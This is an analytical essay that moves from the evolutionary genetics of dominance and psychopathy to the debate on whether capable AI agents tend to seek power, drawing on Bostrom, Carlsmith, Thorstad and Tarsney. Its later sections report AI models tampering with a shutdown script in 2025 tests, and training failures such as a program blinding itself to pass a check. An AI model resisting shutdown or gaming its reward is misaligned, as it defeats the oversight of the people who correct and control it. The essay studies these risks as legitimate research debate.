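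This account predicts that domineering people do better where few others are domineering, and that at the usual mix they do about as well as everyone else. It could explain why a population contains both bullies and peacemakers, but the same balance can arise in a population whose members are all alike. Suppose every animal fights in 40 per cent of its meetings, chosen at random. Both animals then fight in 16 per cent of meetings, one fights in 48 per cent and neither in 36 per cent, exactly as when four animals in ten are Hawks, which always fight. An animal earns 1.2 on average whether it fights or retreats, so no other mixture of the two does better. The model therefore predicts how much fighting occurs, but not whether some animals fight more than others.

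To explain stable personalities, a theory must also explain why behaving the same way each time is an advantage. One possible reason is reputation. If neighbours remember who fights, they will give way to a known fighter, who then gets many prizes without risking injury and so benefits from keeping up the reputation. Another is practice, since someone who has won a dozen fights is probably better at fighting than someone who has always backed down. But neither reason requires the difference to be genetic. Two genetically identical boys could end up behaving differently because one happened to win his first fight.

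### Good years and bad years

Payoffs can also change with the weather, the food supply or the neighbours. In 2004 Niels Dingemanse and colleagues reported on wild great tits in the Netherlands that they had tested for how quickly they explored an unfamiliar room. Fast-exploring females survived better than slow ones in years when winter food was scarce and worse when it was plentiful. In males the pattern was reversed. Human environments have varied at least as much. A man who liked giving orders might have prospered in a chiefdom at war but been driven out of a band of hunter-gatherers like those in Boehm's survey.

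Evidence from other animals is mixed. *The influence of spatiotemporal conditions and personality on survival in reintroductions* reports that among European mink released into the wild, those that explored more survived less well in 2012 and better in 2013, as the theory predicts. But bolder mink survived better in both years, so changing conditions don't explain why mink still differ in boldness. *Evolutionary quantitative genetics of behavioral responses to handling in a wild passerine* reports that in a population of wild blue tits, aggression towards a person handling the bird had a heritability of about .35, and young raised by more aggressive males were more likely to join the breeding population.

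These studies are short and usually measure only part of an animal's success. *Personality variation in a marine snail and heterogeneous selection in natural populations* (2025) points out that boldness might speed up an animal's growth but shorten its life, so a researcher who measured only growth would wrongly conclude that boldness is always beneficial.

Changing conditions don't easily preserve variation either. *Does fluctuating selection maintain variation in nest defense behavior*, a 2022 study of peregrine falcons, explains that two types can both last only if they do equally well over the long run. Suppose a bold type multiplies its numbers by 1.2 in good years and 0.8 in bad ones, while a cautious type keeps the same numbers every year. Both average 1.0. But after one good and one bad year, the bold type has 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its original numbers, and after a century of alternating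 years it has about 13 per cent. The cautious type would slowly replace it. Differences between places preserve variation better, because a type that is declining in one valley can thrive in the next and return through migration.

### Strong arms and short tempers

All these answers assume that people inherit different degrees of eagerness. Another possibility is that everyone inherits the same capacity but develops it differently. Everyone can grow calluses, for example, but only people who use their hands a lot do so. The psychologist David Buss has long argued that humans share one set of social strategies, and that development switches them on or off to suit each person's circumstances, according to *Evolutionary and differential psychology* (2013). For instance, a boy learns to insist if others give way when he does, or to be agreeable if he loses every quarrel.

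Twin studies would still classify the resulting differences in desire for power as genetic, because identical twins are about equally tall and strong. But the genes responsible would affect muscle and bone, not the desire for power directly.

The best evidence concerns anger. Aaron Sell and colleagues argue that anger is a way of bargaining, in which a person threatens to cause harm or withdraw help to get others to take his interests more seriously. The threat works better for people who can carry it out, so stronger people should get angry more easily. Studies in Western and non-Western societies have found that they do, according to *Strength is negatively associated with depression* (2022). Weaker people in Western samples also tended to be more neurotic, perhaps because those who can't defend themselves benefit more from watching for threats.

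*Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations* (2025) tested a different part of the theory by giving Brazilian participants the same descriptions of conflicts that Sell's team had used in six other cultures. All six original predictions held up again. This suggests that anger works much the same way everywhere, but it doesn't show that strength affects how easily a person gets angry.

The link between strength and anger could also have other causes. Hormones at puberty might affect both muscle and temper, or angry young men might spend more time lifting weights. Researchers could randomly assign people to several months of strength training and test whether they became easier to anger. If they didn't, people might still adjust their anger to their strength in childhood.

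The evidence on extraversion is weaker. In 2011 Aaron Lukaszewski and James Roney reported that stronger and more attractive people were more extraverted, and proposed that people adjust their extraversion to how well it is likely to work for them. In 2015 Haysom and colleagues tested this in a large sample of twins, using looks, intelligence, height and body mass instead of strength. These traits did not adequately account for the inherited differences in extraversion.

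Strength probably matters less for power among adults than among schoolboys, since people can also gain rank through prestige. But the same reasoning could apply to skill, a rich family or a large group of friends. This reasoning also fits experiments in which people came to want status more after researchers gave them high status.

### Psychopathy as a strategy

Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, combined two of these ideas to explain psychopathy. A person who cheats without remorse does well among trusting people. As cheats become more common, people grow suspicious and cheats increasingly meet one another, so cheating becomes less successful. In Mealey's account, a small number of people inherit a psychopathic character, which persists because it is rare. Others do not inherit it but become callous and manipulative when their circumstances make this advantageous. *Is Psychopathy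 a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (2021) calls these primary and secondary psychopathy.

Two kinds of evidence mildly support her view. Left-handedness is slightly more common in people whose brains developed abnormally, so if psychopathy is a disorder of brain development, psychopaths should be left-handed more often. The 2021 paper pooled 16 studies and found that they were not. *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* (2012) found that violent offenders who scored higher on psychopathy were less likely to have harmed their relatives. We would expect this if selection had shaped psychopathy as a strategy, because relatives carry many of the same genes. But a trait could show both patterns without ever having been useful.

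Other scholars objected at once. Mealey modelled cheating as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player who cheats does better than one who cooperates, whatever the other player does. Cheats would therefore keep their advantage however common they became, and would eventually take over, unless players could recognise and avoid them. Colman (1995), in *Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and mixed-strategy evolutionary equilibria*, called this model inappropriate and preferred a version of Chicken, also known as the Hawk–Dove game.

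Colman's change gives rare strategies an advantage, but it also brings back the other weakness of Hawk–Dove. If cheating is advantageous in, say, 4 per cent of dealings, the balance could be a few people who always cheat or a whole population that occasionally does. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (2026), which reports Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with people and computers, argues for the second version, in which a minority of actions, rather than of people, are psychopathic.

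In *The sociopathy of sociobiology* (1995), Crusio called Mealey's evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and thought she had read too much into the genetic evidence. In 2004 he argued that at least one other hypothesis explained her data equally well. The most direct test would be to count children. If psychopathy is a strategy in balance with honesty, psychopaths should have had about as many surviving children as other people over many generations. Today's families are a poor guide to the past, because prisons, contraception and child support have changed what a faithless father gains and loses. *Selfish risk-seeking can provide an evolutionary advantage* (2022) notes that research on whether psychopathic traits are adaptive has given contradictory results.

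### Thousands of tiny effects

In the ruff, a wading bird, a single inherited block of DNA determines which of three mating strategies a male follows. Most males defend small mating territories, some display alongside the territory owners, and a few look like females and mate by stealth. The block passes from parent to chick in one piece. If its genes lay far apart, they would be shuffled in every generation, and some birds would have the plumage of one kind of male and the behaviour of another.

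Geneticists have found nothing like this in human personality. In *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (*Nature*, September 2026), Ted Schwaba and colleagues combined data from 46 groups of participants, totalling between 611,037 and 1.14 million people depending on the trait. They found 1,260 variants associated with the five broad personality traits, 824 of them new. Common variants together explained between 7.4 and 10.6 per cent of the differences in each trait, according to the psychobiologist Juan Ordoñana, writing for Science Media Centre Spain. In their 2025 review, *Personality Genomics*, Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues think that many thousands of variants may be involved, each with an extremely small effect.

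This makes it unlikely that selection maintains separate inherited types of leaders and followers, or of cheats and honest people. An advantage to being rare could still limit the average level of aggression, but with thousands of scattered genetic variants involved, people would vary continuously. Psychopathy may be different, since these studies measured ordinary traits.

The findings are harder to interpret as evidence on mutation–selection balance. The 2012 estimate of 7.2 per cent has held up well. A smaller study, *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits* (Power and Pluess, 2015), gave 15 per cent for neuroticism and 21 per cent for openness, but with only 5,011 people either figure could easily have been 8 points too high. Common variants therefore explain much less than the 30 to 60 per cent that twin studies attribute to genes. Rare variants, which mutation–selection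 balance predicts, could fill the gap, but so could combinations of genes. *Personality Genomics* lists both among the likely reasons. Careless answers also account for part of the gap. In a 2025 preprint of the *Nature* study, correcting for them raised the estimates from 4.8–9.3 per cent to 10.5–16.2 per cent.

Selection also acts weakly on genetic variants with tiny effects, which makes the original puzzle less puzzling. Suppose that people one standard deviation more eager for power had 1 per cent more children, and that one variant raised eagerness by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Its carriers would have 0.01 per cent more children. Geneticists often put the long-term breeding population of our ancestors at about 10,000, and at that size chance outweighs selection when an advantage is below roughly 0.005 per cent. The variant's advantage would be only about twice that, so selection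 would change its frequency very slowly.

Selection can move the average of a trait influenced by many genetic variants a long way without using up the differences. In an experiment that began in Illinois in 1896, plant breeders grew each generation of maize from the ears with the most oil. After about 100 generations the oil content had more than quadrupled, and the plants still varied enough for it to keep rising. So it isn't surprising that people still differ in how much they want power. The risks of fighting are a plausible reason why the average person isn't far more eager for it. As more people try to dominate, each of them meets more rivals, and groups that can combine against a bully add to the risk. If a moderate desire for power did best on average, many different combinations of variants could produce it, and mutation would keep adding new variants.

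Penke, Denissen and Miller argued in 2007, on more theoretical grounds, that selection maintains differences in personality because different levels of a trait suit different conditions. Bates (2007), in *Out of the Armchair*, complained that they were trying to explain personality from theory instead of data. Far more data exist now, but they concern the five broad personality traits. There seems to be no genome-wide study of the need for power or of the wish to dominate. The nearest trait that geneticists have studied on this scale is extraversion, which covers sociability as well as the wish to take charge.

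## Do differences among people count against the claim that capable agents tend to seek power?

Natural selection seems to have left some people much more eager for power than others. Yann LeCun thinks such differences should reassure anyone who worries about artificial intelligence. In a social media post written while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he argued that the drive to dominate is much stronger in some people than in others and has nothing to do with intelligence. He wrote that evolution gave us this drive because we are a social species with hierarchies. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives, he wrote, but orangutans, though clever, don't because they are not social. He also argued that a politician's staff are often cleverer than the politician, yet most of them don't want his job. LeCun expects engineers to design AI systems that resemble those staff members.

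Yann LeCun repeated the argument at a conference in India in February 2026. According to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he said that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines would want to dominate only if somebody built the desire into them.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made an earlier version of the case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes a similar argument from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who complains that people who fear AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, although "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is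 Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, quotes a later passage in which Pinker gives women as an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without becoming ruthless conquerors.

Some of these supporting claims are weak. On average, men want to impose their will on others more than women do, but the gap is modest. If the questionnaire scores follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten women score higher than the average man. Zador and LeCun also write that people who seek power are rarely the smartest among us. That would be true even if power-seeking and intelligence were unrelated, because few people are among the smartest.

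A hospital consultant may know exactly what she could do as chief executive and be likely to get the job, yet not apply. So people must need something more than ability and an understanding of what power is good for to seek it, and an AI system might lack that however capable it is. There are probably many people like her, since the wish for power seems to be only weakly related to intelligence.

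### What LeCun is arguing against

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the thesis of instrumental convergence in 2012, following earlier work by Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom argued that things such as staying in existence, gathering resources and improving one's own abilities would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, the goals it wants for their own sake, in a wide range of situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these things. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It needn't care about its own survival, but it can't fetch the coffee if it has been destroyed.

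Carlsmith describes a simple illustration from an OpenAI experiment. The researchers trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated room with blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, though this earned no reward in itself, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith cautions that it is unclear how much planning these players did, and nobody was trying to discourage them from seizing things.

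Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that people run together several claims under Bostrom's heading. In plain words, they are:

- Usefulness: power would help agents to achieve most goals.
- Pursuit: many intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- Catastrophic pursuit: many intelligent agents will probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

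Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The usefulness of money is therefore a poor guide to what he will do to get it. Worries about AI depend on the claim that AI would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad thinks that defenders of this claim have mostly argued that power would be useful to AI.

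### Three candidates for mayor

Suppose three equally able people are each thinking of running for mayor. Each has a 0.2 chance of winning and would give up money, effort and evenings worth 10 points to her. A candidate's expected gain is 0.2 times the value she places on the office, minus 10, so running is worthwhile only if she values the office at more than 50 points.

A scholar values the office of mayor at 20, mainly because the mayor sets the library's budget. A reformer values it at 80 because she wants to rebuild the bus network. An objector also puts the good she could do at 80, but she thinks it wrong to rule over other people and counts that wrong as a loss of 200 if she wins.

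| Person | What winning is worth to her | Expected gain at cost 10, chance 0.2 | Expected gain at cost 2, chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | 20 | −6 | 16 |
| Reformer | 80 | 6 | 70 |
| Objector | 80 − 200 = −120 | −34 | −110 |

In the hard race only the reformer runs. If the cost falls to 2 and the chance of winning rises to 0.9, the scholar runs too, although she is no more ambitious than before. The objector still refuses, and would do so even if running cost nothing and she were sure to win. An easier race makes running worse for her because she is more likely to win.

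The example shows why it is hard to learn much from people who don't seek power. The scholar and the objector behave the same way in the hard race, so an observer who saw only that race couldn't tell that one of them would change her mind. The reformer might stay out of the race too if losing had consequences. If she also lost 10 points when defeated, say because her employer resented the campaign, her expected gain would fall from 6 to −2.

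Greater ability would mostly make seeking power less demanding and more likely to succeed. More scholars would then run for office, but people who abstain because they think seeking power is wrong would still think so. An argument from people who abstain therefore needs to show that they do so for moral reasons.

A few experiments have offered people nearly free power. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment, some people paid a few pence to avoid deciding for strangers, much like a mild version of the objector. But power in that experiment couldn't help them get anything else they wanted. The experiment tested whether people like deciding for others, while most real power is attractive because of what it brings.

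### Why capable people might abstain

Carlsmith's most basic reply to LeCun is that the argument for expecting AI to seek power starts from the usefulness of power for achieving objectives, not from human ambition. An AI system with no inherited urge to dominate could therefore still have a reason to gain control of money or computers. If LeCun is right about where the human drive comes from, there is one less reason to expect AI to seek power, but the usefulness of power is still a reason.

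That answers LeCun's point about evolution, but human behaviour is still relevant. People also plan, understand what power is good for, and have goals that it would serve. If the usefulness of power reliably led capable agents to seek it, people should seek it too. The consultant who doesn't apply may be a counterexample to that claim, whatever the origin of anyone's ambition.

Carlsmith replies to her case that people don't seek various kinds of power in their present circumstances because their abilities are close to those of their rivals, laws and lack of time constrain them, and many ways of getting power would break moral rules that they accept as binding in their own right. Most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too small, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. They are like the scholar in the easy race.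 Even the many people who told Bain and Bongiorno that $10 million would be enough would presumably pick up the cheque, if only to give most of it away.

Resistance from other people also makes power riskier to seek. A hunter who tries to give orders to his band risks ridicule, desertion or death, so a sensible person may not try, however much he would enjoy it. Carlsmith makes a related point about murder. Killing somebody seldom helps people achieve their goals, so the fact that most people rarely even consider it doesn't necessarily show that training can remove a whole class of plans from a person's mind. Carlsmith expects that people without a conscience, living in violent and lawless places where murder often would help, consider it much more.

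He also accepts that an AI system could plan well and have faulty objectives without ever considering plans to gain power. His example is a system that runs an electricity grid and wrongly sends all the power to one of two towns during certain storms, but doesn't try to take over more computers or stop engineers from correcting it. Carlsmith thinks engineers would find such a system hard to build reliably, because it would have to understand that more control would help and consistently ignore this. He calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, which could turn out to be false of the systems people build.

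### Scruples as a human peculiarity

The objector refuses power even when she could get it with little effort or risk, so effort and risk don't easily explain her scruples. Her scruples might depend on something peculiar to humans. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, proposes that the human brain contains what he calls Approval Reward. When you and another person are attending to each other, you feel good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased. You then come to feel the same way when she is absent and you only imagine what she would think. In Byrnes's account, this is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching, and why they seek credit and status.

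If Byrnes is right, LeCun's evolutionary account is incomplete. Our history as social animals may have given us a desire to dominate others, but it may also have given us most of our reluctance to do so. A machine without this history could lack both, in which case it would not crave rank but would also have no qualms about pushing aside people who were in its way.

Byrnes suspects that people seek prestige mainly because of Approval Reward, which he thinks is weak in sociopaths, and seek dominance because of another drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths. Cheng and colleagues draw roughly the same distinction, between earning respect and intimidating people. But in questionnaires, people who want admiration also tend to want control, so this evidence doesn't show two cleanly separate drives.

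The proposal is speculative. Byrnes traces the effect to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that he describes as hypothesised. One reader objected that if Approval Reward can explain saving up for a car, as Byrnes thinks it can, it can explain almost anything. Another observed that people often treat distant strangers callously, which suggests that their restraint is strongest toward people whose opinion they care about. It is also unclear whether an artificial version would work. Byrnes says he has strong concerns but no proof that it would fail.

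How much this matters for AI depends on where a system's abilities come from. Byrnes grants that today's language models, which learn from text people wrote, behave as if they had something like Approval Reward. He thinks imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know, and that stronger systems will have to learn by finding whatever achieves a goal, as game-playing programs do. Such a system wouldn't pick up human scruples. If imitation goes further than he expects, AI systems may inherit human reluctance, and perhaps human differences too.

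### When a few seekers are enough

A defender of the thesis could also accept that most capable agents will, like the objector, not seek power. Carlsmith's argument for a catastrophe requires only that some AI systems seek power in harmful ways and that the harm grows until people lose control. If each of 100 separately built systems had an independent 1 per cent chance of seeking power, the probability that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

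The calculation assumes independence, but copies of one system aren't independent. A hundred copies with the same training will probably have much the same values, so the probability that at least one of them seeks power might be close to 1 per cent. But if one did, the others might well do the same.

Variety gives human groups some protection, because ambitious people face a majority who would rather stop them. A single bully, for example, is rarely a catastrophe for a band of hunter-gatherers. Whether a few power-seeking AI systems would be a catastrophe likewise depends on whether people and other AI systems could restrain them. Many copies with the same aims would be more dangerous than the same number of systems with different aims, because the copies would have less reason to oppose one another.

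### Would people refuse the whole world?

Very few people seek permanent control over everybody else, and Thorstad thinks this isn't only because they expect to fail or to lose too much by trying. He writes that most normal people find the prospect of world domination "rather unappealing" and would turn it down if offered it.

Most people would probably decline to rule the human race, but this doesn't conflict with Carlsmith's example of the cheque, because most would still pick up a billion dollars from the pavement. They could spend the money on a quiet life, whereas ruling the world would be a job and would mean overriding everyone else's wishes. Lammers and colleagues found that people usually want power in order to be free of others, and they can have that freedom without governing anybody.

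But nobody has tested whether ordinary people would refuse power by making them a real offer, and Thorstad gives no survey or experiment to support the claim. Someone who took power reluctantly might also be unwilling to give it up after ten years. Magee and Galinsky argue that having power changes people in ways that help them keep it, and people to whom Anderson and colleagues gave high status in experiments came to want it more. Even if nine people in ten would always refuse, the one who accepted would matter a great deal if the offer were real.

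### How far would an AI system's values have to differ from ours?

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have some goals their designers didn't intend. For example, a system might care slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which would be harmless. A system would need a much more serious error in its goals to seek power catastrophically. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, as if the objector had put the wrong of ruling at 5 instead of 200. Or it might value something else enough to outweigh that harm, as if the office were worth 1,000 to her. With either change, the objector would run in the easy race.

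Researchers have shown on a small scale how training can produce goals that nobody intended. A program rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its own head so that it could see no dry ones. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys, and where there were many, it collected them and ignored the chests. Russell imagines a future system, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, that gives tumours to everyone alive to test its drugs.

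Thorstad replies that these failures involve very simple systems or imaginary ones. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its answer listed sensible strategies and ruled out giving people tumours because that would cause needless harm. He concludes that a system with a good grasp of human morality is much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

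His test shows that the model could recognise the moral objection, but not that it would act on it. A con artist can understand what his victims value and still cheat them. Carlsmith worries that people will reward AI systems for behaviour that looks good to them, and that these rewards will become less reliable as systems do things people can't check. The human evidence offers some support for each view. Most people who understand moral rules are moved by them to some degree, but people high in psychopathy are moved much less, even though they can usually explain the same rules.

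### What can be predicted from usefulness alone?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much can be predicted about an agent whose final goals are completely unknown. He treats a position as more powerful when it lets an agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more likely. He assumes that agents choose whatever gives the best expected result by their own standards. On that assumption, if one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer it. If the position improves the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly prefer it and may even run risks to reach it.

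In practice, few positions are better in every respect, and sometimes we can't tell which of two gives more power without knowing what an agent wants. Suppose a school will choose its next head from four candidates by a weighted lottery, and a governor can take one of two roles. In one role she can remove a candidate, which leaves the other three with equal chances. In the other she can raise one candidate's chance to a half, which leaves the other three with a sixth each.

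A governor who dislikes only one candidate should take the role with the veto. It guarantees her a good result, whereas the other role leaves a one-in-six chance that the candidate she dislikes is chosen. A governor who likes only one candidate should take the other role, since it gives her favourite a chance of a half instead of a third. Both governors are equally able and both seek power, but they prefer different roles because they want different things.

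Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it liked. Almost every agent of the kind he models would find such power attractive, unless it could already expect very good results without it or would have to give up too much to get it. The usefulness of power predicts much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have many rivals, and seeking power is risky and rules out pleasant things such as a private life. In such a world, one would expect capable people to differ as much as they do in how much they seek power.

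Tarsney leaves room for agents like the objector, who might dislike seeking power in itself. An agent with a strong enough dislike would not seek power even when doing so would serve its other goals, so no kind of power could attract every agent. But Tarsney points out that a dislike of seeking power is no more likely than a liking for it if we know nothing about an agent's preferences. The example of human scruples counts against the claim only if there is a reason to think that AI systems will share them.

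Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so obliging that any one of them could get whatever toppings he asked for. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. This changes when people want different things and won't give way. An AI system that wanted more computing power might buy it, and would come into conflict with people mainly if they tried to stop it or needed the same supplies.

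### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour keeping one's options open. The best known of these theorems comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In a toy version, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in one of two places. If its favourite of these three end states is picked at random, that favourite is in the room two times in three, so most possible preferences favour staying switched on.

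Thorstad objects that the result depends on how many states we count. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a closed network of harmless states where the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has seven states and the room has two, the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland seven times in nine. Engineers could then make such agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that sounds absurd, it is probably because a sensible agent would see that the seven states are much the same and value them alike. But then we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states, in Dreamland or elsewhere.

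He makes the same point about people. Faced with an old lady at a crossing, he could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of reordering his preferences among these would make him a criminal. Yet he isn't lucky to want to help, because his upbringing and character made helping far more likely than a count of the possibilities would suggest. What an AI system wants will similarly depend on its training.

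How an agent chooses among plans matters as well as what it wants. Suppose a candidate has a 60 per cent chance of winning an election honestly and a 70 per cent chance if she lies. Those odds don't determine whether she will lie. One candidate picks whichever plan is most likely to succeed, while another rules out lying before she compares the rest. Engineers could in principle build an AI system to choose in either way. The claim that capable agents will seek power therefore includes an assumption about how they choose, and people who understand equally well what they would gain by dishonesty choose differently.

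### How AI systems have behaved

In staged tests in 2025, some language models interfered with a shutdown script so that they could finish a task, while others let it run. The interference looks like seeking power as a means, since staying in operation helped the models finish, and it didn't require a built-in wish to dominate. It counts against LeCun's view that machines would seek control only if somebody hardwired the desire. But interfering with a script is far less than trying to rule humanity, and the tests don't show what the models would have done with an easy route to much greater power. They are still better evidence than GPT-4o's answer about cancer, because they concern the behavior of systems rather than one system's reply to a question.

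### Which claim does human variation weaken?

Differences among people don't weaken the claim that power is useful for most goals. The scholar stays out of a hard race for office because the office isn't worth the trouble, though it would still help her with the library. The consultant who doesn't want to run her hospital probably still wants some control over money and her own working life.

Differences among people limit the claim that capable agents will pursue power. Nearly everyone pursues some power, so Bostrom's modest conclusion that many intelligent agents will do so still holds. But people of similar ability vary widely in how much power they pursue, what kind, and what they will give up for it. Intelligence alone is a poor predictor of whether a capable agent will seek a particular kind of power. One also has to know what the agent values, what it would have to give up in the attempt,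 and how likely it is to succeed.

Differences among people count most against the claim that capable agents will pursue power to the point of catastrophe. The usefulness of power isn't enough to support that claim, because people know that power is useful and most of them stop far short of catastrophe. Some stop for reasons like the objector's, which would still apply if power were easy to get. Restraint and high ability can therefore exist in the same mind, and LeCun is right that a brilliant subordinate with no wish to take over is possible.

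How much these differences count against the claim depends mainly on how many people who don't seek power abstain because of their values and how many because success is difficult, and the evidence on that is poor. Nearly everything psychologists know about the wish for power comes from people with close rivals and limited time, for whom power is hard to gain. An AI system far more capable than anyone around it could gain power easily. If its restraint came only from the difficulty of succeeding, that restraint would disappear. If it came from values like those that restrain some people, it could last, but engineers would first have to give the system those values, and the fact that some people have them doesn't show that engineers can.
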